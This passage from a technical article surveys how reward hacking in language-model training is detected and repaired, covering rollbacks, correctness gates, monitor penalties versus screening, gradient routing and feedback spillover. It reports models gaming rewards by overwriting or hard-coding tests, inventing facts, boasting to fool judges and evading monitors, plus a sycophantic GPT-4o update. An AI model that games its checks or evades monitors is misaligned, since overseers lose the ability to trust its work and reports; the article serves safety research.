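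Roussel also compared a hacked policy with a harmless one that had moved about as far from the old policy. Three of six statistics from the logs separated the two perfectly. But a statistic that detects hacking should follow the gap between reward and true score more closely than distance from the old policy, and none of the six did.

These results come from one seed, one model with 0.5 billion parameters, and one list of 156 words. The hacked policies all learned from similar scripts and exploited the same reward, so a hack that uses ordinary words might go unnoticed.

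The first alarm would also be hard to use on longer tasks, because each decision multiplies the weights again. The effective sample size is roughly 1 divided by the average squared weight. If each decision multiplies that average by 1.1, the effective sample size is about 0.56 after 6 decisions and below 0.05 after 32. A model that writes hundreds of tokens would set off this alarm after almost any update.

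An alarm that stops by itself may still have been correct. In one of the failed attempts at reinforcement learning, the model began to prolong its games to collect more tiles, and the average game length reached 6 turns. By the end of training, the average had fallen back to 3.75 turns, and the final policy did not hack the reward.

### Checking the measuring instrument

The hack that Roussel withdrew came from a noisy measurement. Every policy started from the same random seed, but one random generator chose both the secret words and the policy's guesses. Policies that played longer games used more random numbers, so they got different words afterwards. Measured this way, the policy's true score seemed to fall by 0.051. When Roussel gave every policy the same list of words, two retrained copies showed changes of −0.002 and +0.002. The list of prompts therefore needs to be fixed directly,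 because a shared seed doesn't guarantee that policies get the same ones.

Whether a policy appears to have improved can depend on the measure. One hacked policy solved 64.5% of its games, compared with 53.0% for the starting model, but it took longer to solve them, and its true score fell from 0.245 to 0.207.

Roussel found in earlier experiments that a single training run can look like an improvement, a failure or a reversal depending on how people measure it. In one run on grade-school math, accuracy rose with training from 26.5% to 32.5% when the model sampled its answers and a program took the last number as the result. When the model always chose its most likely next token and a language model read the answers, accuracy fell from 46% to 32%. The second test had only 50 questions, so the fall could be partly due to chance.

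Engineers can measure an old checkpoint again with the current software to check whether the measurement itself has changed. If the old checkpoint's result has also changed, the policy is probably not the cause. In Roussel's project, the same starting model solved 57.5%, 60.5% and 53.0% of its games under three versions of the evaluation.

Faults in the training software can also produce the classic pattern of reward hacking, in which the training reward rises while the held-out score falls. Verma describes two such faults. In one, training and evaluation wrap the prompt in different formatting, so the model receives unfamiliar inputs during evaluation. Formatting errors that are common in evaluation but absent in training suggest this fault. In the other, an agent's training loss mistakenly includes the text that its tools return, so the agent learns to recite retrieved passages. Changing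 the reward would not fix either fault, because neither involves a loophole in the reward.

### From an alarm to a repair

If the instrument and the software are sound, the next step is to read rollouts, starting with those that earned the most reward, because a hack that greatly increases reward should be more common among them. If 10% of all rollouts use a hack, reading 20 at random gives an engineer an 88% chance of seeing at least one that does. If 40% of the top-scoring rollouts use it, reading five of those gives a 92% chance.

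Comparing rollouts from before and after the alarm makes a new habit easier to spot. Once engineers suspect a particular habit, Wang, Hao and colleagues advise measuring how common it is at widely spaced checkpoints to find where it rises, then looking closely at the checkpoints around that rise. The case is convincing if the habit is rare early on, then spreads, and still earns reward in later rollouts.

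Looking only at the first and last checkpoints can show that a hack exists, but not when it began. One detector that Wang, Hao and colleagues tried compared only those two checkpoints and dated a hack to step 631, although it had begun around step 116. Repeatedly checking the midpoint of the remaining range would have narrowed 631 steps to about ten in six checks, provided the hacking kept increasing. A language model can do much of this search. The group's best detector used about 1.7 million tokens per run, which cost roughly five cents.

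Engineers then need to test the suspected loophole directly. The quickest test is to close the loophole and score the suspicious rollouts again, which requires no training. If rollouts that earned high reward now fail, their reward depended on the loophole. A stronger test is to resume training from a checkpoint before the alarm and compare runs with the loophole open and closed, as in the tests with planted hacks.

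Engineers should also run the held-out goal measure straight away, instead of waiting for the next scheduled evaluation, and use the two results together to help decide what to do.

| Held-out goal measure | Side metric with the loophole closed | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Stays normal | A hack that uses this loophole | Return to an earlier checkpoint and repair the reward |
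| Falls | Still moves | Another loophole or a fault in training | Keep investigating |
| Steady or rising | Stays normal | A hack that has not yet done visible damage | Repair the reward now |
| Steady or rising | Still moves | Harmless drift | Record the cause and set a new baseline |

In some runs, the coding model that overwrote its own tests went through a stage like the one in the third row, which is easy to dismiss because nothing seems to be wrong.

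Engineers should return to a checkpoint from before the hack began to spread, which may be well before the alarm. The start is often uncertain, so it is safer to choose a checkpoint from before the earliest plausible step. Wang, Hao and colleagues had separate scores for quality and for the planted bonus, but their estimate of when one slow hack began still ranged from step 301 to step 443, depending on the thresholds. After a rollback, the policy may well learn to exploit the loophole again if it stays open.

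The best repair removes whatever let the hack raise the reward, as when Cursor's engineers began to count invalid tool calls as failures. Penalizing the side metric is a poor repair, because the policy can learn to keep the metric normal while it continues to hack.

A repair may also have to cover the training data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how its models came to overuse "goblin" and "gremlin", which a reward signal had favoured. The words became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking after the company retired its "Nerdy" personality in March. GPT-5.5 never had that personality, yet it used them more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI found many examples of both words in the data it had used for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. It removed the reward signal and filtered the data for creature words. Its search also turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres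 and pigeons, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so anyone who removes a habit by matching words needs to read the matches first.

Sometimes engineers can't find or close every loophole. Deng and colleagues built a simulator that predicts when hacking will become dominant under a given training recipe, and used it to choose the order of the training problems. With that order, training ran 96.6% longer before hacking became dominant. Reordering the problems delays hacking but doesn't remove the loophole, so the held-out checks still matter.

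After a repair, the old baseline may no longer apply, because a new reward can also change normal behaviour. Engineers should collect new readings and check the rollouts behind them. In case the repair failed, they can also make the CUSUM temporarily more sensitive by starting $S$ at half its limit instead of zero. According to the figures in *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, this reduces the average time to detect a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 checks to 6.35. False alarms become only slightly more frequent, from one every 465 checks to one every 430.

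### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes warning signs the company had before the release.

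The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably made the problem worse because they can favour agreeable answers.

Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations, which generally looked good. A small number of users also tried the model in an A/B test against the existing version and seemed to like it. But some expert testers who had talked to the model said that it "felt" slightly off. Some were concerned about its tone and style, though none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had no measurement to weigh against the good results, and it decided to launch.

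The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The testers' unease worked like an alarm from a side metric. By itself, it showed that something had changed, but not what had changed or whether the change was bad. The A/B test was a poor check on this update, even though it looked like stronger evidence. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to the reward. A model that had learned to please users would probably do well on both the reward and the test.

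OpenAI described its choice as whether to hold back the update based only on the testers' subjective impressions. With a short delay, it could also have asked the testers what felt wrong, collected examples and written a test. The company has since added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the only evidence is indirect or qualitative and the A/B results look good. This rule will sometimes delay a harmless update, but outsiders can't estimate how many of the alarms would be false, because OpenAI doesn't report how often testers felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out to be fine.

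## What happens when a metric is used to select or train the policy

OpenAI has a rule that testers' unease can block a launch, so their impressions affect which models reach the public. Any side metric has a similar effect once engineers act on it, and how long it stays informative depends partly on how they act.

A metric can be used in four ways, each putting more optimization pressure on it than the last. Monitoring it adds none, because the policy doesn't depend on the result. Using it to choose among finished checkpoints or training settings adds some, because it then affects which policies are kept. Discarding flagged rollouts during training adds more, because it changes what the policy learns from. Penalizing the metric in the reward adds the most, because it directly trains the policy to improve the metric.

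### Discarding finished runs

Suppose 40 of 100 finished runs hack, and a metric flags 80% of the hacked runs and 10% of the clean ones. If engineers discard every flagged run, they keep 8 hacked runs and 54 clean ones, so the share that hack falls from 40% to about 13%. In odds, the calculation is

$$\frac{P(\text{hack}\mid\text{no flag})}{P(\text{clean}\mid\text{no flag})}=\frac{P(\text{hack})}{P(\text{clean})}\times\frac{P(\text{no flag}\mid\text{hack})}{P(\text{no flag}\mid\text{clean})}=\frac{0.4}{0.6}\times\frac{0.2}{0.9}\approx 0.15$$

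The 0.2 is the metric's miss rate. Discarding finished runs doesn't change it, because the metric didn't affect their training. A penalty can change it. If the miss rate rose from 20% to 90%, 36 hacked runs and 54 clean ones would go unflagged, so 40% of the unflagged runs would be hacked, the same rate as if engineers picked runs at random.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025), a post by Matt MacDermott on the forum LessWrong, argues that using a test for misaligned AI to check trained models is very different from training models to pass it. In its example, 10% of a team's training ideas produce an aligned model, and 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones pass the test. If the team tries random ideas until a model passes, that model has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the team instead trains models with a penalty for failing the test, and models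 can easily get around the test, the chance is probably still about 10%.

MacDermott compares this to finding a French speaker. Alice asks strangers to translate a sentence and gives a prize to the first person who can. Bob advertises the prize and the sentence in advance, so people who don't speak French can look up the answer.

The 50% figure depends on having enough money to try again. Only 18% of models in the example would pass, so the team would need between five and six training runs on average. The figure also depends on the ideas being independent, which commenters on the post doubted.

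Assuming that runs are independent is an even bigger problem for reward hacking, because runs in the same environment share its loopholes. Suppose an environment has a 40% chance of having a loophole that every run exploits, and a 60% chance of having none. If the first run passes, the chance that it hacks is 13%, as before. But if the first run fails and the second passes, the chance that the second hacks is 54%, because the failure was evidence of a loophole. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, recommends using failures to learn which training methods to abandon, instead of just trying again.

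The reply also argues that training on a test can sometimes produce better models, even though it weakens the test. In the example with 100 runs, suppose a penalty raises the miss rate to 90% but cuts the number of hacked runs from 40 to 10. Then 9 hacked runs and 81 clean ones go unflagged, so 10% of the unflagged runs are hacked, compared with 13% after selection alone. The policies are better even though the metric has become useless, but engineers would need a held-out goal measure to know this had happened.

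### Picking the best checkpoint

Engineers often keep the checkpoint with the best reading instead of discarding those past a threshold. The KL divergence between the selected candidates and randomly chosen ones limits how far this can shift the outcome. Suppose a reading beats a fraction $u$ of all candidates. Picking the best of $n$ independent candidates multiplies the chance of keeping one with that reading by $nu^{n-1}$, compared with a random pick. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected candidates gives

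$$\mathrm{KL}=\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

If some candidates tie, the divergence is smaller, so in general $\mathrm{KL}\le\ln n-(n-1)/n$. This upper bound is about 0.19 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for the best of 2, 2.05 for the best of 20 and 3.62 for the best of 100.

Picking one of 20 candidates also can't make any outcome more than 20 times as likely. If 1 in 1,000 candidates has a certain hack, the selected one has it at most 2% of the time. Reinforcement learning can make hacks far more common. In the coding environment where Qwen3-4B learned to overwrite its tests, training raised hacking from 0.09% of answers to about 79%. A similar increase through selection would require picking the best of more than 1,700 answers, even if hacked answers always scored highest.

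These limits apply to one round of selection. If engineers pick the best of 20, continue training from it and pick again, each round can add as much as 2.05 nats. MacDermott concedes that developers usually do something like this, because they use earlier scores to decide what to try next.

When engineers choose the checkpoint with the best score, that score also tends to overstate how good the checkpoint is. Among 20 equally good checkpoints with independent errors, the best score is on average 1.87 standard errors too high. Verma at first chose checkpoints using about 36 questions per dataset, which gives a standard error of about 8 percentage points when accuracy is near 50%. One checkpoint scored 66.7% and 41.7% on two datasets, but 55.6% and 35.0% when tested on 500 questions from each. Engineers should therefore test the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts before they trust its score.

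### Penalties and screening

Discarding rollouts during training, or *screening*, resembles discarding finished runs, except that the policy then learns from the hacks the metric missed. Suppose missed hacks start as 1 in 1,000 answers and each update multiplies their odds by 1.2. After 50 updates, they would make up about 90% of answers, even if screening removed every hack the metric caught.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared penalties with screening in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B in three environments and ran every setting ten times. In the coding environment, the model could overwrite its tests. In the medical one, it could earn partial reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. In the third, it wrote short biographies and could earn extra reward by inventing facts.

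They used two kinds of monitor: a *probe* (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity) and a larger language model that judged the answers. Both are more elaborate than a side metric, but a penalty based on either one puts it under the same kind of pressure.

In most coding runs, the policy still hacked when the researchers simply penalized flagged answers. Simulated monitors, made by adding random errors to an exact check for hacking at a fixed rate, did better. Because the errors were random, they had no pattern for the policy to learn. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or beat real monitors whose accuracy before training was similar or higher.

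The rewards help explain why the miss rate matters so much. Passing the tests earned 3 points, code that compiled earned 0.5, and a flag subtracted 3. If a monitor catches 90% of hacks, a hack earns $3.5-0.9\times3=0.8$ points on average. An honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time, with a 10% chance of a false flag, earns $0.35\times3+0.5-0.1\times3=1.25$. With the same rate of false flags, hacking earns more than honest attempts once the monitor catches fewer than 75% of hacks.

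Neither weak penalties nor monitors that rarely raised a flag reduced hacking. Stronger pressure suppressed it more often, but with a double-weight penalty that grew with the monitor's score, 40% of runs degenerated into giving only wrong answers.

Screening seems to preserve a probe better than a penalty does. With screening, the probe's score for a given text stayed the same throughout training, whereas penalties tended to shift it. However, some screened runs still hacked in ways the probe had missed from the start, and screening did not help with the language-model judge.

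A low rate of hacking doesn't prove that the monitor still works. The researchers trained another probe on hacks from three earlier runs and used it as a penalty in seven new ones. The penalty suppressed hacking, but the probe's score for the same text fell by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. Testing a monitor before training is also not enough to show how well it will work during training. Four language-model judges performed similarly on a fixed test, but the model trained against the strongest, GLM 5.1, solved 19.4% of the problems, compared with 12.7% for the one trained against Qwen3 235B.

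The researchers then improved the design for the other two environments. They lowered the threshold for a flag, used easier problems, switched to a stronger judge, and used the probe for screening. In the medical environment, hacking fell by 22 to 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In the biography environment, the improved judge eliminated the hacking, but the improved probe reduced it by only 9 points. That probe had caught 68% of the hacks in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during training.

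Easier problems reduced hacking even without a monitor. In the coding environment, every unmonitored run on the hard problems hacked, compared with 60% on an easier set. This remedy is attractive because it doesn't use any metric to select or train the policy. But all these results come from one model with 4 billion parameters, and Wong and colleagues found no intervention that fully removed hacking without affecting performance.

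### When a penalty leaves other hacks

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied a monitor that recognized only one kind of hack. They trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles in which the model returned both a solution and the code that tested it. Before reinforcement learning, the model hacked on 4.7% of attempts.

A penalty removed the hack that the monitor could detect. The model then hacked in a different way on about 26% of attempts, and changing the size of the penalty made little difference. The monitor read zero, so anyone relying on it would have concluded that the model was not hacking.

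Using the metric to select a model would have led to the same mistake. The researchers ranked the models produced by standard methods using only what a developer could see, scoring each model by its reward minus twice its rate of detected hacks. The top-ranked model was a penalized one that hacked on 28% of attempts.

Screening also failed in six simpler environments, where the researchers trained a 135-million-parameter model. Both screening and penalties nearly eliminated the detectable forms of each hack but left high rates of the undetectable forms.

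*Gradient routing* uses the monitor's flags without changing the reward or discarding anything. It works as follows:

1. Add two sets of neurons to the model, one permanent and one temporary, and freeze the original network.
2. When the monitor doesn't flag an attempt, update both sets.
3. When it does flag an attempt, update only the temporary set.
4. After training, remove the temporary set.

The researchers also trained the permanent set alone on ordinary coding problems, so that it would work without the temporary set. A flag never lowers the reward, so the policy gains nothing by avoiding flags. With both sets in place, the model used the detectable hack on up to 38% of attempts, so the monitor still had hacks to detect. After the researchers removed the temporary set, the model hacked on only 1.6% of attempts, and its success rate on puzzles it could not hack was 79%, up from 60% before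 training. When they updated both sets on every attempt and then removed one, the model still hacked about 22% of the time.

Ward and colleagues deliberately chose environments where penalties fail, so the experiment doesn't show how often penalties fail in practice. Gradient routing can fail too. In a simple addition task, swapping the detectable and undetectable forms of the hack left the final model hacking about 60% of the time. A noisy side metric such as answer length would probably be a poor basis for routing, because its false alarms would put useful skills into the part of the model that engineers later remove.

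### The search agent's five-part reward

Verma's search agent shows what can happen when simple side metrics become part of the reward. The reward combined two former diagnostics, grounding and the number of searches, with three other measures:

$$R=F_1+w_gG-w_cC-w_rD-w_aA$$

$F_1$ measures how well the answer's words match the reference answer, from 0 to 1. $G$ is grounding, $C$ is the cost of tool calls, $D$ measures repeated or very similar queries, and $A$ counts malformed calls. The $w$ terms are weights.

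This is the run in which held-out accuracy fell from 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9% at step 1,000, with a training score of about 0.50. Grounding and the search count, at roughly one search per question, both looked healthy throughout the fall. The run collapsed at around step 1,302. Verma doubled the maximum rollout length in case the agent was running out of space, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

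Verma writes that the agent had learned to "search a lot", which doesn't match the figure of about one search per question. The figure is more plausible, since the reward penalized every call.

Such a reward can rise while accuracy falls. For example, suppose grounding has a weight of 0.3, each search subtracts 0.03 from the reward, and the other penalties are zero.

| Agent | Average $F_1$ | Grounding | Searches | Reward |
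|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.35 | 60% | 3 | 0.44 |
| Later checkpoint | 0.28 | 88% | 1 | 0.51 |

The weights seem to matter more than Verma claims. Verma argues that the fault lies in adding the parts together, and that changing the weights would only move the hack elsewhere. But in this example, a grounding weight of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.01 per search would put the earlier checkpoint ahead, 0.38 to 0.36. The weights also mattered in the biography environment, where the reward added scores for detail, correctness and quality, and the only loophole was a doubled weight on detail. Correctness rose from 0.23 to 0.49 during training with equal weights, but fell to 0.11 with the doubled weight, while detail reached 0.96.

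The drop in accuracy of Verma's agent may also be partly noise. If the evaluations used 36 questions from each of six datasets, a drop of 6.9 points would be about 1.7 standard errors. The later collapse makes a real decline more likely, but the collapse could have had a separate cause.

### The correctness gate

Verma's repair was to pay for good habits only when the answer was at least partly correct:

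$$R=F_1+F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,(w_gG-w_cC-w_rD-w_aA),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The factor $F_1\,\sigma(F_1)$ is the *correctness gate*. It is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when $F_1$ is 0.5, and 0.73 for a perfect answer. With a grounding weight of 0.3 and no penalties, a wrong but fully grounded answer received a reward of 0.3 under the old formula and receives 0 under the new one. A correct and fully grounded answer receives about 1.22. The gate increases gradually with $F_1$ so that the policy can still learn from partly correct answers.

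According to Verma, the gate stopped the hacking, and a comparison run without it survived but performed worse. In one comparison, the gated agent's average accuracy was 28.2%, only slightly above the 26.8% from step 500 of the ungated run, though the two evaluations may have differed. The gate may therefore have prevented a decline without improving the agent much.

The main limit of this gate, Verma explains, is that it works only if the agent sometimes gets answers at least partly right. If $F_1$ is close to zero on almost every rollout, the gate stays closed and the agent learns nothing from the other measures. In that case, Verma suggests starting with supervised training or easier tasks.

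The gate also switches off the penalties when an answer is wrong, so an agent facing a question it can't answer could repeat a search 20 times without being penalized. Verma's design for web agents avoids this by always applying the penalties for unsafe actions, invalid calls and loops. It gates only extras such as efficiency.

A gate is also only as reliable as its test of correctness. If a coding model overwrites its tests, a gate based on those tests will pass the hacked program. Grounding is still not a side metric under gating, because training rewards it in correct answers. A high grounding score may therefore mean only that the policy was trained to raise it.

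### Length penalties

A length penalty subtracts a small amount for each token, so the reward becomes $R=\text{score}-\lambda L$, where $L$ is the number of tokens and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. Engineers may add one when answers fill up with padding. The penalty can make answers shorter, but if a faulty reward model caused the padding, that model may still give higher scores to headings, confident phrases or other features that add few tokens.

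In a coding task, the length penalty can favor a hack. Suppose an honest program has 450 tokens, a hard-coded one has 150, and both pass the tests. Without the penalty, each scores 1. With a penalty of $\lambda=0.0005$ per token, the honest program scores 0.775 and the hard-coded one 0.925.

GRPO can magnify this. A group in which all four programs pass normally provides no learning signal, but a length penalty makes their rewards differ. If two of the programs are honest and two are hard-coded and shorter, dividing by the standard deviation gives the hard-coded ones an advantage of about +1 and the honest ones about −1, even if the penalty weight $\lambda$ is very small.

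Wong and colleagues note that some earlier experiments relied on length penalties to get models to hack. When answers grow longer, it is safer not to penalize length but to fix whatever rewards it, such as a biased reward model or the way GRPO averages its loss. Researchers can then still use average length to check whether the fix worked.

### Which metrics collapse first

These cases suggest that a metric soon stops working as a warning if the policy can easily change its value while still hacking, and lasts longer if it measures something the hack can't work without. The survey by Wang and colleagues similarly explains that policies readily exploit surface features such as length and formatting because these are easier to produce than better reasoning.

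| Metric under pressure | Could the policy fix the reading and keep the hack? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Searches per question | Yes, by searching once | The count looked healthy while accuracy fell |
| Grounding, measured by shared words | Yes, by staying close to the retrieved text | It was about 88% while accuracy fell |
| Number of facts in a biography | Yes, by inventing facts | Detail rose to 0.96 while correctness fell to 0.11 |
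| A monitor for one kind of hack | No, but other hacks were available | That hack vanished, and another appeared on about 26% of attempts |
| An exact check for overwritten tests, with random errors | No | It matched or beat real monitors of similar or higher accuracy |

In the arithmetic puzzles, the monitor was tied closely to one hack. The penalty eliminated that hack, but the model found another. Engineers should therefore look for what all the hacks in an environment have in common. The three main types of hack in the puzzles all changed code that the model should have left alone, so comparing that code with the original would have caught all three.

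The exact definition of a metric also affects how easily a policy can keep the hack. In the traffic simulation, the car that blocked the ramp was easy to spot because it stood still. If engineers penalized only a speed of zero, the car could creep forward and still block the ramp. It would be harder for the car to block the ramp and still score well on a count of the cars that join the highway.

The evidence for the principle is suggestive but not strong. The cases involve different models, tasks and amounts of pressure, and once a metric has collapsed, it is easy to say that it could have been changed without losing the reward. It would be better to predict the order in which metrics will collapse before training against them. Engineers could take 100 hacked answers from a run with a planted loophole, edit each one until a metric looks normal, and score it again. If the principle is right,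 the metric should collapse early when 90 of the edited answers still earn the reward, and last longer when only 5 do. Engineers could then test these predictions by penalizing each metric in a separate run.

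## When a metric nobody trained on stops working

Penalizing one metric can weaken others that engineers kept out of the reward, an effect researchers call *feedback spillover*. The metrics all measure the same behaviour, so when training changes a policy's answers to satisfy one metric, it can also change the readings of the rest.

Suppose a coding model's hard-coded programs average 150 tokens and its genuine solutions average 400. Engineers penalize the model when a monitor flags its programs, which happens more often when they lack explanations. The engineers also track program length but leave it out of the reward. The model learns to add 200 tokens of comments to each hard-coded program, describing an algorithm the program doesn't use. Hard-coded programs now average 350 tokens, so length barely distinguishes them from genuine solutions.

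### Training against one monitor and tracking the rest

In July 2026, Aether Research, an AI safety group, measured this effect in Qwen3-8B, a small language model. The model wrote programs that only had to pass a public test, so it could hard-code the answer. Without hacking, its score levelled off at around 60%, so hacking could still earn it much more reward.

Apart from a small length penalty, the reward was

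$$R=R_{\text{task}}-\lambda P$$

where $R_{\text{task}}$ is 1 if the program passes and 0 otherwise, $P$ is a suspicion score from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda=1$, a hack that gets a suspicion score of 0.9 earns 0.1, and one that gets 0.2 earns 0.8. The policy can therefore gain a lot by making its hacks look innocent.

The researchers trained against one of six measures of suspicion at a time and tracked the other five. Four of the measures came from two language models, each of which judged the trained model's answer either alone or together with its reasoning. The weaker judge, Claude Haiku 3, started with an AUROC of 0.9, and the stronger one, DeepSeek-chat, with 0.99. The other two measures were probes, one for general deception and one for hacks on these particular problems.

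The probes read the internal activity of a frozen copy of the starting model as it processed the policy's text, rather than the policy's own activity. The same text therefore always got the same score, so if a probe became less accurate, the cause had to be a change in what the policy wrote.

### Evasion and degradation

The study measured accuracy with $d'$ ("d-prime"), the distance between the average hack and the average honest answer in standard deviations:

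$$d'=\frac{\mu_{\text{hack}}-\mu_{\text{honest}}}{\sigma}$$

Here the $\mu$ terms are average suspicion scores, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores within each group, which this simple version assumes is the same for both. If the scores are also normally distributed, $d'$ converts directly to AUROC:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. A $d'$ of 0 gives an AUROC of 0.5, a $d'$ of 1 gives 0.76, and a $d'$ of 3 gives 0.98.

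A policy *evades* a measure when its hacks get lower suspicion scores than before. The measure *degrades* when it becomes worse at distinguishing hacks from honest answers. Evasion can occur without degradation, because the scores of honest answers may fall by just as much. The table gives an invented example with a standard deviation of 0.10 and an original threshold of 0.55.

| | Average honest score | Average hack score | $d'$ | Old threshold: hacks caught, honest answers flagged | New threshold: hacks caught, honest answers flagged |
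|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.40 | 0.70 | 3 | 93%, 7% | – |
| Evaded only | 0.20 | 0.50 | 3 | 31%, under 0.1% | 93%, 7% (at 0.35) |
| Evaded and degraded | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1 | 31%, 7% | 69%, 31% (at 0.45) |

At the old threshold, the measure catches 31% of hacks whether it has degraded or the policy has only evaded it. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 restores the original performance if the policy has only evaded the measure. If the measure has degraded, no threshold restores that performance, and catching 93% of hacks again would mean flagging 69% of honest answers.

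### What happened to the held-out measures

The clearest degradation came in a run against the weak judge that read the model's reasoning. The policy began to repeat hundreds of times that its code was perfect and excellent. This completely fooled the weak judges, whose $d'$ fell to zero.

The strong judge that read the reasoning was not part of the reward, but its $d'$ fell from 3.75 to 1.25 and its AUROC from 0.996 to 0.810. Honest answers started to look suspicious to the judge, probably because the policy boasted in those too. The boasting did not make the hacks look innocent. If the scores were normally distributed and engineers set the threshold to flag 5% of honest answers, the share of hacks the judge caught would have fallen from about 98% to about 35%.

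A simple count of the word "perfect" would probably have risen sharply in this run. Engineers would have known from the rise that something was wrong, but not which answers were hacks.

Across the runs, training against a probe strongly degraded all the language-model judges, and training against a weak judge degraded the probes. Training against a strong judge instead made most of the other measures better at recognizing hacks. The policy rarely fooled the strong judges, and it mostly learned to hack only when the penalty was low.

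These directions are less certain than the existence of spillover. The researchers trained one model a few dozen times in one environment, and many error bars were wide. The measures also degraded slightly in runs without any penalty, so the researchers subtracted that effect. They could not explain why some held-out measures seemed to degrade more than the one in the reward.

Metrics left out of the reward seemed more prone to evasion than to degradation. That would be good news, because engineers can correct for evasion by setting a new threshold. However, the researchers were unsure how seriously to take this result.

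### Predicting spillover

The Price equation suggests how far a held-out measure should move. Let $p$ be the penalized score and $h$ the held-out score. If all hacks pass the tests and a small update makes each hack less likely in proportion to $p$, the average of $p$ among hacks changes by $-k\,\mathrm{Var}(p)$ and the average of $h$ by $-k\,\mathrm{Cov}(p,h)$, for some small constant $k$. The change in $h$ for each unit of change in $p$ is therefore

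$$\beta=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(p,h)}{\mathrm{Var}(p)}=\rho\,\frac{\sigma_h}{\sigma_p}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two scores among hacks, and $\sigma_h$ and $\sigma_p$ are their standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.5 and standard deviations of 0.1 for $h$ and 0.2 for $p$, the slope is 0.25. If training lowered the penalized score of hacks by 0.4, the held-out score would fall by about 0.1.

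Engineers could estimate this slope before training from hacks they already have, but the estimate assumes that training only changes how common those hacks are. If training produces a new kind of hack, or boasting in every answer, the estimate could easily be wrong.

Aether estimated similar slopes from its completed runs. When a strong judge's suspicion scores for hacks fell, the weak judges' scores fell by at least as much. The slope from a weak judge to a probe was much smaller, at about 0.1. The slopes for the strong judges are based on small changes in score, often from 1.0 to 0.9, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if a policy fooled those judges completely.

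Another experiment suggests that people are not very good at predicting spillover. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)* (megasilverfist, 2026) describes a contest based on 24 behavioural traits. The researchers trained models to show more or less of each trait and measured the effect on all 24. Entrants then predicted the effects without seeing the results.

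The contest scored predictions by their rank correlation with the measured effects, and the highest possible score was about 0.85. The best outside entry, Quine, scored 0.36 ignoring the cells it left blank, and 0.28 counting them as predictions of no effect. These scores are better than chance but too low to justify skipping a direct test. The models learned from examples instead of a reward, so spillover during reinforcement learning could be easier or harder to predict.

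### Does this apply to simple counts?

Aether tested monitors and probes, so applying its results to answer length or the number of tool calls is an inference. The same mechanism should apply, because these counts depend on the policy's output just as a frozen probe does. In the example with added comments, if program lengths have a standard deviation of 100 tokens, the comments reduce $d'$ from 2.5 to 0.5 and AUROC from 0.96 to 0.64.

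If the policy also pads its honest programs by 200 tokens, hard-coded programs average 350 tokens and honest ones 600. $d'$ is still 2.5, so engineers only need to set a new threshold.

Some forms of spillover may affect counts less than they affect monitors. A policy can persuade a weak judge that its code is excellent, but persuasion doesn't change the number of files it edited. But a policy can easily shift many counts by accident; for example, the boasting that fooled the weak judges would also have made answers longer.

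### Policies that reason about their grader

Spillover comes from training on a related measure, but a policy that thinks about how people will judge it might adjust a metric even without such training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its beliefs about what a grader rewards guide its behaviour. The grader can be a reward model, an evaluation or a monitor.

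A model can seek reward without hacking it. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a model that notices it could hard-code the answers to some tests, reasons that a grader would probably catch it, and solves the problem properly. No side metric would move, because the model does what its designers wanted. Meinke worries that the same model would behave badly when it expected no grader, or one it could fool.

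*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) describes a late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 that was asked for a random odd number. Stray text next to the request indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

A prompt like this is an unreliable test, because models can recognize it. GPT-5.5 did so in one case and chose the style that users preferred. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs through training:

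1. Generate thousands of articles, memos and transcripts in which a grader prefers one option, such as single quotation marks in code, and OpenAI's leadership prefers the alternative.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on these documents.
3. Fine-tune another copy on documents that reverse the two preferences.
4. Give both copies the same tasks and compare how often they choose the option.

The documents need the conflict with leadership or another party because a model might otherwise assume that everyone shares the grader's taste. If $f$ is the option, the *grader gap* is

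$$\text{gap}=P(f\mid\text{grader prefers }f)-P(f\mid\text{grader prefers the alternative})$$

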